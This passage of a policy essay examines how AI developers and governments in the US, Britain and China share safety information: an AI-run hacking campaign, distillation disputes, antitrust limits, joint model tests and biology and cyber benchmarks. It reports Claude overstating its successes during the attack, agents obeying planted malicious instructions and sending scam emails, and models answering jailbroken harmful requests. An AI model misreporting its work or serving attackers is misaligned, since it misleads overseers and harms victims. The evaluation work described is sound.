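According to Anthropic, Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, and people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. Anthropic also admitted that Claude had exaggerated its successes, sometimes claiming to have obtained passwords that turned out not to work. The company banned the accounts, notified organisations the group had attacked and worked with the authorities.

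Several security researchers complained that the report omitted technical indicators, the victims' names and the evidence against China. Without the indicators, other defenders could not search their own records for the same intruders. Some critics doubted the 80 to 90 per cent figure, because Anthropic did not explain how it had measured the division of work and because the attackers had relied largely on ordinary hacking tools. Anthropic also had to correct a statement that the model had made thousands of requests per second.

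The complaint about indicators is fair, because Anthropic presented the report as a warning to other defenders. Anthropic may have sent the indicators privately to other companies or to the government, but outsiders could not use them or check the attribution. The description of the disguise was still useful, because any developer, including a Chinese one, could test whether the same story would work on its own model.

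China's foreign ministry said that it was not familiar with the report and that China opposed hacking and acted against it. The ministry had little reason to say more, because the government best placed to stop the attackers was also the one under suspicion, as with the American messages to Moscow in 2016. The report could therefore hardly serve as a cooperative warning to Beijing. If Anthropic had blamed a criminal gang operating from China, Chinese police could have acted on the same details without embarrassing their own government.

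### The distillation dispute

Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, is an ordinary technique that companies use to make small, cheap versions of their own models. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University, told a Senate committee that outside researchers' use of it also largely counts as legitimate, as long as they are not building a commercial competitor (Toner 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competing ones.

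In February 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each said that others had distilled their models without permission. Google described an attack of 100,000 queries, according to Lawfare. Anthropic gave the fullest account in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), accusing three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | What it sought, according to Anthropic |
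|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, marking of answers, replies that avoid censored topics |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | reasoning and tool use by agents, coding, computer vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding and tool use by agents |

DeepSeek, the most famous of the three, accounted for less than 1 per cent of the exchanges. Accounts averaged about 700 exchanges each, which would not look strange for a busy programmer. Anthropic says it recognised the campaigns because variations of the same prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. It traced them through IP addresses and other request metadata, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

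Those details are specific, and inventing them would have been a legal and political risk for Anthropic. But Anthropic did not publish the underlying records, and it had an interest in the conclusion. It supports American export controls on advanced chips, and it argued in the same post that distillation undermines them.

The US government then made the same accusation. In April the White House accused actors based mainly in China of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In September the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies already named. It said that the six had extracted billions of tokens, the fragments of text that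 models process, and that the Chinese government was probably aware of this. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* reports a further claim, that Moonshot had used a "significant" amount of data from Anthropic's Fable to train Kimi K3. On 30 September OpenAI also accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

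China's commerce ministry called the advisory groundless. In *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the state-run *Global Times*, Chen and Li (2026) report that the ministry considers distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, and accuses Washington of applying a double standard. The ministry had claimed in July that many American companies distilled Chinese models. It threatened countermeasures if the United States used the distillation claims as a pretext to act against Chinese companies.

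The charge of a double standard has some force, since Elon Musk has admitted in court that xAI used OpenAI's outputs in training. But it does not rebut the allegation about fraudulent accounts, because a company that lies about its identity and location has done something an ordinary customer has not, even if both use a model's outputs for training.

Chinese officials were a little more flexible in private. At talks in Chengdu in July, they said they were open to acting where distillation amounted to intellectual property theft, but they made no concrete commitment, according to a November 2026 Reuters investigation carried by The Straits Times as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. Some Chinese developers have since asked their regulator what separates ordinary use of a foreign model from organised collection.

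Reuters also found disagreement about how much distillation matters. An American official said Washington considered it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one of several factors, along with engineering, algorithms and data. Counting exchanges cannot settle the question, because a few good answers may help a model more than a million routine ones. In 2024 researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected only about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, turned them into 10,750 bilingual training examples for an Alibaba model, and described the work openly in a paper.

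American companies pooled evidence, at least partly through the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic wrote in February that industry partners had seen the same actors on their own platforms, and that it was sending technical indicators to other laboratories, cloud providers and the authorities. The same day, the Forum published *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), which explains the methods without accusing any company. In April, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies were using the Forum to detect attempts at adversarial distillation. OpenAI confirmed it was taking part. Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment, according to The Star's *US tech giants unite to combat model copying in China* (2026). The public does not know what the companies exchanged.

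The companies had a good technical reason to pool evidence. The NSA, FBI and CISA say that the Chinese developers spread their requests over many providers so that no single company would see the whole campaign. ExecutiveGov's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns* reports that the agencies also recommend that model developers, cloud platforms and resellers compare what they see. But a group limited to Forum members leaves out xAI, whose Grok models were among the targets.

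It is less clear that this sharing is about safety. The Forum argues that the copy acquires the original's abilities without its safeguards, so a criminal can use a distilled coding model for attacks that the original would have refused. This is a real danger, especially when the developer releases the copy for anyone to download, though a Chinese developer could add safeguards of its own. US officials have also estimated that unauthorised distillation costs American laboratories billions of dollars a year in profit, according to the person who described the estimate to Bloomberg. The companies therefore have both safety and commercial reasons to share this information, and the sharing doesn't show which mattered more.

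The defences against distillation could also hinder safety work. The agencies suggest that providers limit the reasoning they show to suspected distillers, vary the answers, or move these users to a weaker model without telling them, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). A Chinese researcher running an honest safety evaluation could receive these altered answers and draw the wrong conclusions about the model. The Forum accepts that each distillation method it describes has innocent uses, so providers are likely to mistake some innocent users for distillers.

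Chinese developers now also have less reason to trust the Forum. A Beijing laboratory that found a jailbreak affecting all developers would be reporting it to a group that has gathered evidence against Chinese companies, and such evidence could lead to American sanctions. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that sanctions would be "on the table" for covert distillation that amounted to theft.

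### What American law allows

Antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Telling a competitor about a jailbreak rarely does that. The risk grows if the companies also discuss prices or product plans, or agree to refuse a customer, as they might be tempted to do with one suspected of distilling their models. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed exchanges of cyber threat information were unlikely to cause antitrust problems. But they were considering technical signs of an attack, which differ from a report that a competitor's next model can design a pathogen.

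In June 2026, Meserole asked the congressional committee for clear guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law, especially about distillation. He also asked when the public could demand to see information that a company had given the government voluntarily. The request suggests that the Forum members' lawyers still had doubts more than a year after the members signed the agreement, though the Forum also has an obvious interest in wider legal protection.

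The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 removes some of these doubts. It lets companies exchange cyber threat indicators for defensive purposes, shields them from lawsuits and antitrust claims when they follow its rules, and exempts what they give the government from public records requests. A method of defeating a security control can count as an indicator, which may cover some jailbreaks. But the Act does not treat a mere breach of consumer terms of service as a cybersecurity threat, so it may not protect reports about distillation unless the distillation involves fraud or some other intrusion. The Act was also not written for biological threats, such as a user asking a model about viruses.

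It is also hard for companies to plan a permanent exchange around the Act, because Congress has let it lapse and renews it for only a few months at a time. It expired on 30 September 2025, and Congress revived it that November, at first only until the end of January 2026. A later extension ran to 30 September 2026.

The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, modelled on the centres through which banks, power companies and other industries already exchange cyber warnings. The Department of Homeland Security would lead it, working with CAISI and the National Cyber Director. The centre would send warnings about AI security to operators of critical infrastructure, many of whom are not members of the Forum. Meserole, without naming the proposed centre, advised Congress to strengthen existing channels instead of creating entirely new ones. This would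 save time, but it would also favour the Forum, which he runs.

These measures are all meant to help American companies and their government. The 2015 Act excludes foreign powers from its definition of a private entity, and an American company that sends technical details to a Chinese developer has to consider export controls. Those controls generally do not apply to information that is already public. A company that wanted to warn DeepSeek about a jailbreak might therefore face less legal uncertainty by posting the details online, where attackers could also read them, than by writing to DeepSeek alone.

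## Government testing of AI models: joint among allies, separate for rivals

Two governments can compare test results without the antitrust problems that two AI companies might face, but they still have to decide how much of a test to share. The United States, Britain and their partners have been working on this question together since 2024, without China. The American and British institutes also test Chinese models, apparently without involving the developers.

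### The International Network and its joint tests

Nine countries and the European Union launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Its mission statement (2024) describes the members as technical organisations and builds on a statement of intent from a summit in Seoul that May. Chinese experts had attended the first international AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023. But the Network initially left China out, according to *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), an analysis from Stanford University's DigiChina project.

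Just before the launch, the American, British and Singaporean institutes led a pilot to find out how several countries could test the same model. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) calls it a "proof-of-concept". The model was Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone can download. The testers measured its academic knowledge, its ability in several languages, and how often it made up claims when it should have answered from a text it was given. These subjects are fairly harmless, so the institutes could compare methods without showing each other dangerous questions.

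Singapore, Japan and Britain led a larger exercise for the Paris AI summit in February 2025. It aimed to make evaluations work better across languages, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). The testers tried two downloadable models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in ten languages, including Mandarin, Cantonese, Farsi, Swahili and Telugu. They used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts about privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks.

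The teams kept the models and categories of harm the same so they could see what changed with the language. Safeguards held up better in some languages than in others, and the differences depended on the type of harm. An AI model acting as judge did not always agree with the human reviewers. The teams concluded that evaluators need translations that fit the local culture, better-tested instructions for the AI judge and clearer rules for human reviewers. Otherwise, a badly translated question could make a safeguard look stronger than it is.

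In July 2025 the Network turned to testing AI agents, which can plan a task and use tools to carry it out. The tests covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, according to the Australian government's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). Singapore led the work on leaks and fraud, and Britain led on cybersecurity. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

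The teams took their tasks from public benchmarks and tested both downloadable and closed models. They were more interested in how to run the tests than in the scores. Comparing agents is harder than comparing answers to single questions, because an agent may take dozens of steps, and a small difference in its tools or time limit can affect every later step.

The United States helped lead the pilot but did not take part in the language or agent exercises. The Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) lists every other member as a participant in the language test. The change of US administration in January 2025 may explain the absence, although the United States stayed in the Network.

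A Chinese institute could probably have helped by checking the Mandarin prompts, and it would have learned little from any of these exercises beyond what it could have downloaded. The technical case for leaving China out was therefore weak at this stage. But the members may have wanted a group in which they could later discuss more sensitive tests, and admitting China only to exclude it from those discussions would have been awkward.

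In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025) reported the change. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the new focus to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Governments can agree on how to measure a model even if they disagree about how dangerous it is. The new name also suited an American institute that had dropped "safety" from its own title earlier that year.

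At its July 2026 meeting in Seoul, the Network completed its first guide to best practice, written mainly for independent evaluators. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) also describes a paper from the Canadian institute on what evaluators should disclose. The paper recommends being as open as possible about a test's purpose and method, but withholding what testers learn about jailbreaks and sensitive data on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. Members plan to agree on further practices, especially for testing agents.

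### Sharing the tool but keeping the questions

Institutes can also share the software that runs a test. Britain released a program called Inspect in May 2024, and Singapore released one called Moonshot later that month. Both are free to download. Moonshot, which is unrelated to the Chinese company Moonshot AI, combines benchmarks with tools for trying to break a model's safeguards.

A tester using Inspect supplies the tasks, decides how the model should work on them and sets a rule for scoring the answers. Inspect then sends the tasks to the model, runs any tools the model uses, scores the results and keeps a log. Two institutes can use Inspect with completely different questions, so sharing it reveals much less than sharing the tests, which become less useful once developers can train on them.

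CAISI, the American institute, uses Inspect, the British program. For *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), its report on a Beijing company's model, CAISI rebuilt a public hacking benchmark in Inspect. It also used Inspect's standard agent, which lets a model reason, try a tool, read the result and try again. British testers could repeat much of this work from the published settings, but they would need CAISI to give them the tasks for PortBench, a private benchmark in which a model must rewrite a program in another programming language.

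A shared tool can still reveal an elicitation method, and such methods also pass from China to the United States. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics using a prompt that Z.ai, its Chinese developer, had published, and scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without it. Publishing the prompt therefore helped American officials measure the model more fairly.

Evaluators using the same tool can still get different scores. CAISI says its results on SWE-Bench Verified, a public programming benchmark, tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in the prompt, the agent and the amount of text it lets a model process.

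### What the American and British institutes exchange

The American and British institutes have gone further than the rest of the Network by testing models together before release. NIST, which houses the American institute, refers to a joint pre-deployment test from late 2024. That winter the two institutes ran separate but complementary tests on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then on OpenAI's o1, covering areas including biology, hacking and software development. It is not publicly known how many of their private test questions they shared with each other.

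Their joint report on Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in July 2026 shows more clearly how they combine their work. It uses CAISI's statistical method for comparing models and a simulated company network called The Last Ones, which the British institute also uses in its own reports. CAISI (2026) describes the tests as a small set of public and private benchmarks. Even if each institute ran only its own tests, they had to agree on what the results meant before publishing them under both names.

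Both institutes also depend on American developers for special access. The closed American models in the CAISI report were tested with system-level safeguards, such as filters on answers, switched off so that the testers could measure the models' full hacking ability. Giving a government this version of a model is risky for a company, and American developers have much less reason to take that risk with an institute in Beijing, even if the American and Chinese governments carry out their planned exchange of testing practices.

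### China's counterpart

China presented a counterpart to the safety institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), at the Paris summit in February 2025. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes it as a coalition of existing institutions whose main job is to represent China abroad and advise its government. Unlike the American and British institutes, it did not appear to be set up to test advanced models itself.

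This structure lets the government avoid choosing one institution over its competitors. It also brings in people with influence in Beijing, including Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, and Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Singer and colleagues find the leaders' claim of government support credible but the exact relationship unclear. A foreign institute that gave CnAISDA a confidential result would therefore not know which officials might see it.

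The association could still pass a warning to influential people, or put foreign testers in touch with Chinese institutions that have laboratories. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, a commentary from October 2025, describes that summer's World AI Conference in Shanghai as a chance for foreign visitors to meet the association's members. But CnAISDA has not publicly joined any of the Network's tests, and China was still not a member in July 2026. The Chinese government may also value the association more as a seat at international meetings than as a source of safety rules. Singer and colleagues suspect that Beijing supports it mostly to take part in global discussions.

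### American tests of Chinese models

CAISI can test many Chinese models without CnAISDA's cooperation because their developers publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Anyone with enough computing power can download the weights and run the model. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed CAISI to evaluate advanced Chinese models, and the institute published its first large comparison that September.

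NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compares three DeepSeek models with GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4 on 19 public and private benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20 per cent more of the software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker. In simulations, some of them sent scam emails and stole passwords.

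In November 2025 CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model when it was released, though behind the leading American ones. By then CAISI was publishing regular assessments of China's AI progress, which American officials could use for commercial and military planning as well as for safety.

The next large report covered DeepSeek V4 Pro, which CAISI tested in April 2026. DeepSeek's own figures suggested that the model was about as capable as American models released two months earlier, but CAISI put the gap at about eight months. CAISI had chosen its tests in advance, so it could not pick only the ones on which DeepSeek did badly, and it included private tasks that DeepSeek could not have trained on. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's published results to check that it was running the model properly.

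CAISI's method, adapted from school testing, estimates a model's ability, θ, and the difficulty of each task, δ. The probability, p, that the model solves the task is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

The institute scores models on a scale where each 200-point gain roughly triples the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so the American model's odds were roughly 13 times as high. If GPT-5.5 had an even chance of solving a task, DeepSeek's model would solve it about 7 per cent of the time.

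That single score is an average, and the gap between the models varies widely by subject. On PortBench, GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent and DeepSeek V4 Pro 44 per cent, but both scored 96 per cent on one set of mathematics problems. "Eight months behind" would therefore be a poor guide to how dangerous the DeepSeek model is in a particular field.

### The British estimate

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, puts open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking ability for recent models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Defenders have that long to prepare before the ability becomes available to everyone. A closed model's developer can watch for misuse and ban users, but nobody can recall a model whose weights are public.

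UK AISI gave the models 70 short cyber tasks, with five attempts at each. It also ran them ten times on The Last Ones, a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The table compares the British and American estimates.

| Chinese model | Test | Comparable earlier American model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | American, five subjects | GPT-5 | about 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | British, short cyber tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
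| DeepSeek V4 Pro | British, simulated attack | weaker than Sonnet 4.5 | more than 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | American, overall | GPT-5.2 | about 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | American, cyber | Opus 4.6 | about 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | British, short cyber tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | British, simulated attack | Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |

The two institutes agree closely about GLM-5.2's cyber ability, which makes political bias in the American figure less likely. The British range of four to seven months fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek's model, which did worse than an older American model on the simulated attack. UK AISI treats the simulated attack as weaker evidence because it ran fewer such tests and the network had no active defenders. It may have slightly underestimated the Chinese models because it did not look for special ways to improve their performance.

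Neither estimate indicates how soon a Chinese developer will match Claude Mythos Preview, whose ability to find software flaws alarmed both governments. UK AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open models will repeat that jump. Kimi K3, released on 16 July, performed better than GLM-5.2 but well below the most capable American models. CAISI reports that it reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, against 28.5 for those models, and finished the attack in one of ten attempts. In a separate test of 41 flaws, it never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, while the best American models did so on about 20.

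### Informing a rival or embarrassing it

The September 2025 report was plainly meant both to assess DeepSeek and to embarrass it. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick introduced it as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI", and said that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) repeated the "adversary" label. NIST also counted how often the models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives. Customers may reasonably want to know this, but it doesn't help engineers repair safeguards.

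There is no clear public record of an official Chinese reply to CAISI's tests, but Beijing's complaints in the related dispute over distillation suggest what one might be. China's commerce ministry, MOFCOM, says it opposes American efforts to politicise technology and stigmatise Chinese companies, a complaint that would fit Lutnick's remarks better than the test results. AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) quotes a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson who rejected the accusations but also called for more cooperation on AI.

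CAISI's later reports are more useful to the Chinese developers and fairer to them. They include two favourable results that an agency interested only in propaganda would be unlikely to publish. The 2025 comparison had found an American model that cost 35 per cent less than DeepSeek's best for similar performance, but in 2026 CAISI reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than the nearest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 resisted every public hijacking attack it tried on the model.

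According to the GLM-5.2 report, the model refused most openly malicious cyber requests, even when CAISI used a public jailbreak, but it never refused to build working attacks when CAISI stated no malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models did. Z.ai had not published any safeguard results, so this may have been new even to some of its customers. The company could test for these weaknesses with its own questions, although CAISI kept its biology questions and malicious cyber requests private.

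Z.ai could fairly object to the safeguards comparison, because CAISI tested the American models with their usual filters on but ran GLM-5.2 on CAISI's own servers with no added filters. A criminal who downloads GLM-5.2 could also run it without added filters, so this is the right test of that danger, though Z.ai's own service might have more protection. Using its own servers also let CAISI avoid sending its private questions to a Chinese company's computers.

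It is difficult to tell whether any developer has acted on these reports. GLM-5.2 resisted jailbreaks better than the DeepSeek models had in 2025, but it came from a different company and CAISI used different tests. Criminals can also use the reports to find a model that will help them build an attack. Sending the results privately to the developer first, much as researchers do with software flaws, would give it time to respond. But repairs would not reach copies people had already downloaded, and those users could remove the safeguards anyway.

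Kimi K3 offered a better opportunity, because Moonshot had not yet released the weights. On 23 July, four days before the planned release deadline, the American and British institutes published their warning that the model's safeguards allowed hacking. Moonshot could still have delayed the release or tried to strengthen the model's refusals, but its engineers would have had little time to test a fix before the deadline.

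## Public safety benchmarks used in both China and the West

A Chinese laboratory that does not take part in the joint government tests can still download many of the questions that Western researchers write. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, provides the clearest record of this.

### Western tests in the Shanghai reports

In 2025 Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise that works on AI safety, published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. It sets "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes and "yellow lines" for warning levels at which a developer should add safeguards. The Lab's technical report *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (July 2025) applies the framework to 18 models from American, Chinese and French developers.

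The Lab wrote some of the tests itself, including PACEbench, a set of simulated cyberattacks, and a persuasion experiment with 8,913 people. It also used CyBench, a set of forty professional-level hacking puzzles that Stanford researchers compiled. For biology and chemistry it relied mostly on public Western tests, and ran them with Inspect, the British institute's program. It even cites the Frontier Model Forum, whose exchange of jailbreaks is closed to Chinese developers, when describing the stages at which a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

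BioLP-Bench tests whether a model can find a mistake planted in a laboratory procedure. ProtocolQA, part of a larger set called LAB-Bench, tests whether a model can work out how to fix an experiment that has gone wrong. WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) consists of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, 1,273 of them on biology and 408 on chemistry. SOSBench measures how often a model refuses dangerous requests.

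| Test | Score (per cent) | Human experts | Best American model | Best Chinese model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioLP-Bench | correct answers | 38.4 | o4-mini, 45.1 | QwQ-32b, 21.6 |
| ProtocolQA | correct answers | 79.0 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 73.2 | DeepSeek-R1, 76.9 |
| WMDP, biology | correct answers | 60.5 | o4-mini, 87.7 | DeepSeek-R1, 86.3 |
| WMDP, chemistry | correct answers | 43.3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash, 79.4 | DeepSeek-R1, 78.9 |
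| SOSBench, biology | refusals | none | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 95.6 | DeepSeek-R1, 50.4 |

The Lab concluded that no model had crossed a red line, but it could not rule out that most had crossed a yellow line in biology and chemistry.

The Lab used the experts' scores on the Western tests to set one of these yellow lines. Experts got 61.6 per cent of BioLP-Bench and 21 per cent of ProtocolQA wrong, an average of 41.3 per cent, and a model with a lower average error rate crosses the line. o4-mini averaged about 45 per cent, just short of the line. The Lab warned that testers who tried harder to draw out the models' full abilities might well find that some cross it. An American developer could apply the same line to its own model without contacting the Lab.

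Chinese models had low refusal scores. DeepSeek-V3 refused only 12.8 per cent of the SOSBench biology requests, and none of the Alibaba models refused more than about a third. Two months later CAISI, the American institute, reported that DeepSeek's models were much easier to misuse than American ones. The earlier Shanghai result makes this finding easier to believe, because the Shanghai researchers did not share CAISI's political reasons for reporting it. They also found low refusal rates in some Western models. The French model Mistral Small refused 18 per cent of the biology requests, and Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 4 per cent of the harmful questions in a separate chemistry test.

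Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) updated the Shanghai report in February with 13 newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2, but did not update the biology and chemistry results. They used CyBench again and found that models solved the easy and medium puzzles but failed those that needed long planning. That conclusion was soon out of date, because Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview two months later.

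Concordia AI also runs a Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which began with a report on the third quarter of 2025. According to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, the platform tracks models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, in four areas: hacking, biology, chemistry and loss of control. Concordia built it because developers assess their own models without a common standard or independent checks, and occasional outside tests do not show change over time. American regulators could make the same complaint about American companies, so the platform could be useful to them too.

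### Tests and methods from China

There is less public evidence of Western laboratories using Chinese safety benchmarks than of the reverse. Poor upkeep may be one reason. In ChinAI's *Abandoned?*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding revisited three Chinese safety benchmarks and found that follow-through was lacking. One of them, Flames, was released by Shanghai AI Lab and Fudan University in November 2023 and tests in Chinese whether a model's values are acceptable. Western laboratories would have little use for it unless they were selling to Chinese speakers, and they might disagree with its standard for acceptable values.

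Newer Chinese tests are closer to Western concerns. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), written mainly at the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, tests for the risks of the most advanced models. PACEbench, which Liu and colleagues expanded to 32 simulated environments, might be even easier to use across countries, because whether an agent breaks into a simulated network does not depend on where the tester comes from.

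Testing methods also pass between China and the West through published papers. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) advises developers who release their models' weights. Its authors work at Concordia AI and Z.AI, the Beijing company whose GLM-5.2 model CAISI had tested. The paper recommends that developers retrain their own models for harmful uses before release and measure how dangerous they become. It cites an experiment of this kind on biology and hacking, which OpenAI researchers published in August 2025. OpenAI published this elicitation method, which a leading company might be expected to keep to itself, because it was about to release weights of its own and wanted to show that it had looked for the worst case.

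### AILuminate in Chinese

A benchmark for everyday harms, such as help with crimes or self-harm, is less sensitive than one for biological weapons. MLCommons has tried to make one, AILuminate, that works in several languages. Its working group includes researchers from Stanford, Columbia and TU Eindhoven and engineers from Google, Meta, Microsoft and NVIDIA, according to KMWorld's *MLCommons introduces AILuminate an important benchmark to measure the safety of LLMs*. Singapore's AI Verify Foundation helped design the benchmark. The first version was in English, and MLCommons (2025) added French at the Paris summit.

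MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* describes a Simplified Chinese version that is still a demonstration. The test covers users with little or moderate knowledge who want to harm others or themselves. MLCommons ran it on publicly available systems from leading vendors but hid their names because the test was unfinished. This spares the developers embarrassment but prevents Chinese customers from using the results to choose between systems.

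To grade a system, MLCommons sends it the prompts and has a group of AI models judge which answers break the rules. It then compares the share of bad answers with that of a reference system. If the reference system gives bad answers 2 per cent of the time, a system that does so more than 6 per cent of the time is "Poor", between 3 and 6 per cent is "Fair", between 1 and 3 per cent is "Good", and below 1 per cent is "Very Good". An "Excellent" system must give fewer than one bad answer in a thousand, regardless of how the reference system performs.

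A "Good" grade therefore means only that a system is about as safe as the reference. Chinese and English grades would be hard to compare if the reference system were weaker in Chinese, or if the AI judges were less accurate in Chinese. The rules are also a matter of judgement, and people in Shanghai and Boston may disagree about which remarks about a public figure are defamatory.

MLCommons wrote 24,000 prompts for the English benchmark. Developers can practise on half of them, and MLCommons keeps the other half hidden for official tests. If a system does much better on the practice prompts than on the hidden ones, its developer has probably trained it on the practice set. A Chinese company that wanted an official grade would have to let a US-based consortium judge its system using prompts the company could not see. More Chinese participation might make this easier to accept, but MLCommons'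 *AILuminate multimodal* lists partners for a related project from Singapore, South Korea, Japan, India and the United States, and none from mainland China.

### WMDP and the Virology Capabilities Test

Keeping test questions hidden matters more in biology, where the answers themselves can be dangerous. WMDP and the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) are both designed to measure whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Anyone can download WMDP, but only selected organisations can get the VCT.

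WMDP leaves out the most sensitive material so that it is safe to publish, which means it measures the danger only indirectly. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* compares many of WMDP's questions to a science quiz, and suggests that this is because the benchmark was designed largely to help researchers make models "unlearn" hazardous information. The expert score of 60.5 per cent comes from only two people, who worked without reference material. All the models in the Shanghai report beat that score, including a small Alibaba model that runs on modest hardware. Shanghai AI Lab also noted that earlier models had scored well on WMDP without giving people significantly more help than the internet did.

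SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the Center for AI Safety took the opposite approach with the VCT. According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*, they wrote its 322 questions with 57 expert virologists. A question typically describes an experiment, often with a photograph, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. The questions are meant to test practical knowledge that is hard to find by searching the web. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that virologists with internet access averaged 22.1 per cent on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8 per cent and beat 94 per cent of the experts it was compared with.

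The VCT contains practical problems that a web search will not solve, which makes it a better measure than WMDP but also riskier to publish. The correct answers would help a person trying to grow a virus. A developer could also use the questions and scoring rule to train a model in these skills and check its progress. Bucknall and colleagues raised this danger about measures of harmful capabilities in general. A government weapons programme would probably gain little, since it can employ its own virologists. The greater worry is that the questions would leak, or that someone would train a model on them and release the model publicly.

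American companies share the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). *Latest from the FMF* says that the Frontier Model Forum helped to pay for it through its AI Safety Fund. TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development* quotes Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4.5, which describes the test as "shared across major labs via the Frontier Model Forum". Shanghai AI Lab lists its lack of access to the VCT among the limitations of its report. It had to rely on public tests, which had already become too easy for models. Chinese developers may therefore know less than American ones about whether their models can help with practical virology.

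A developer can publish a benchmark's scores while keeping its questions secret. SecureBio now publishes its results on a dashboard that covers nine model companies and more than a dozen measures, and reports that the leading models have passed the expert baselines. A Chinese official can use the dashboard to learn how dangerous American models have become without seeing any of the questions. Like CAISI, SecureBio can also run downloadable Chinese models on its own computers, which keeps its questions private.

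### How public questions lose their value

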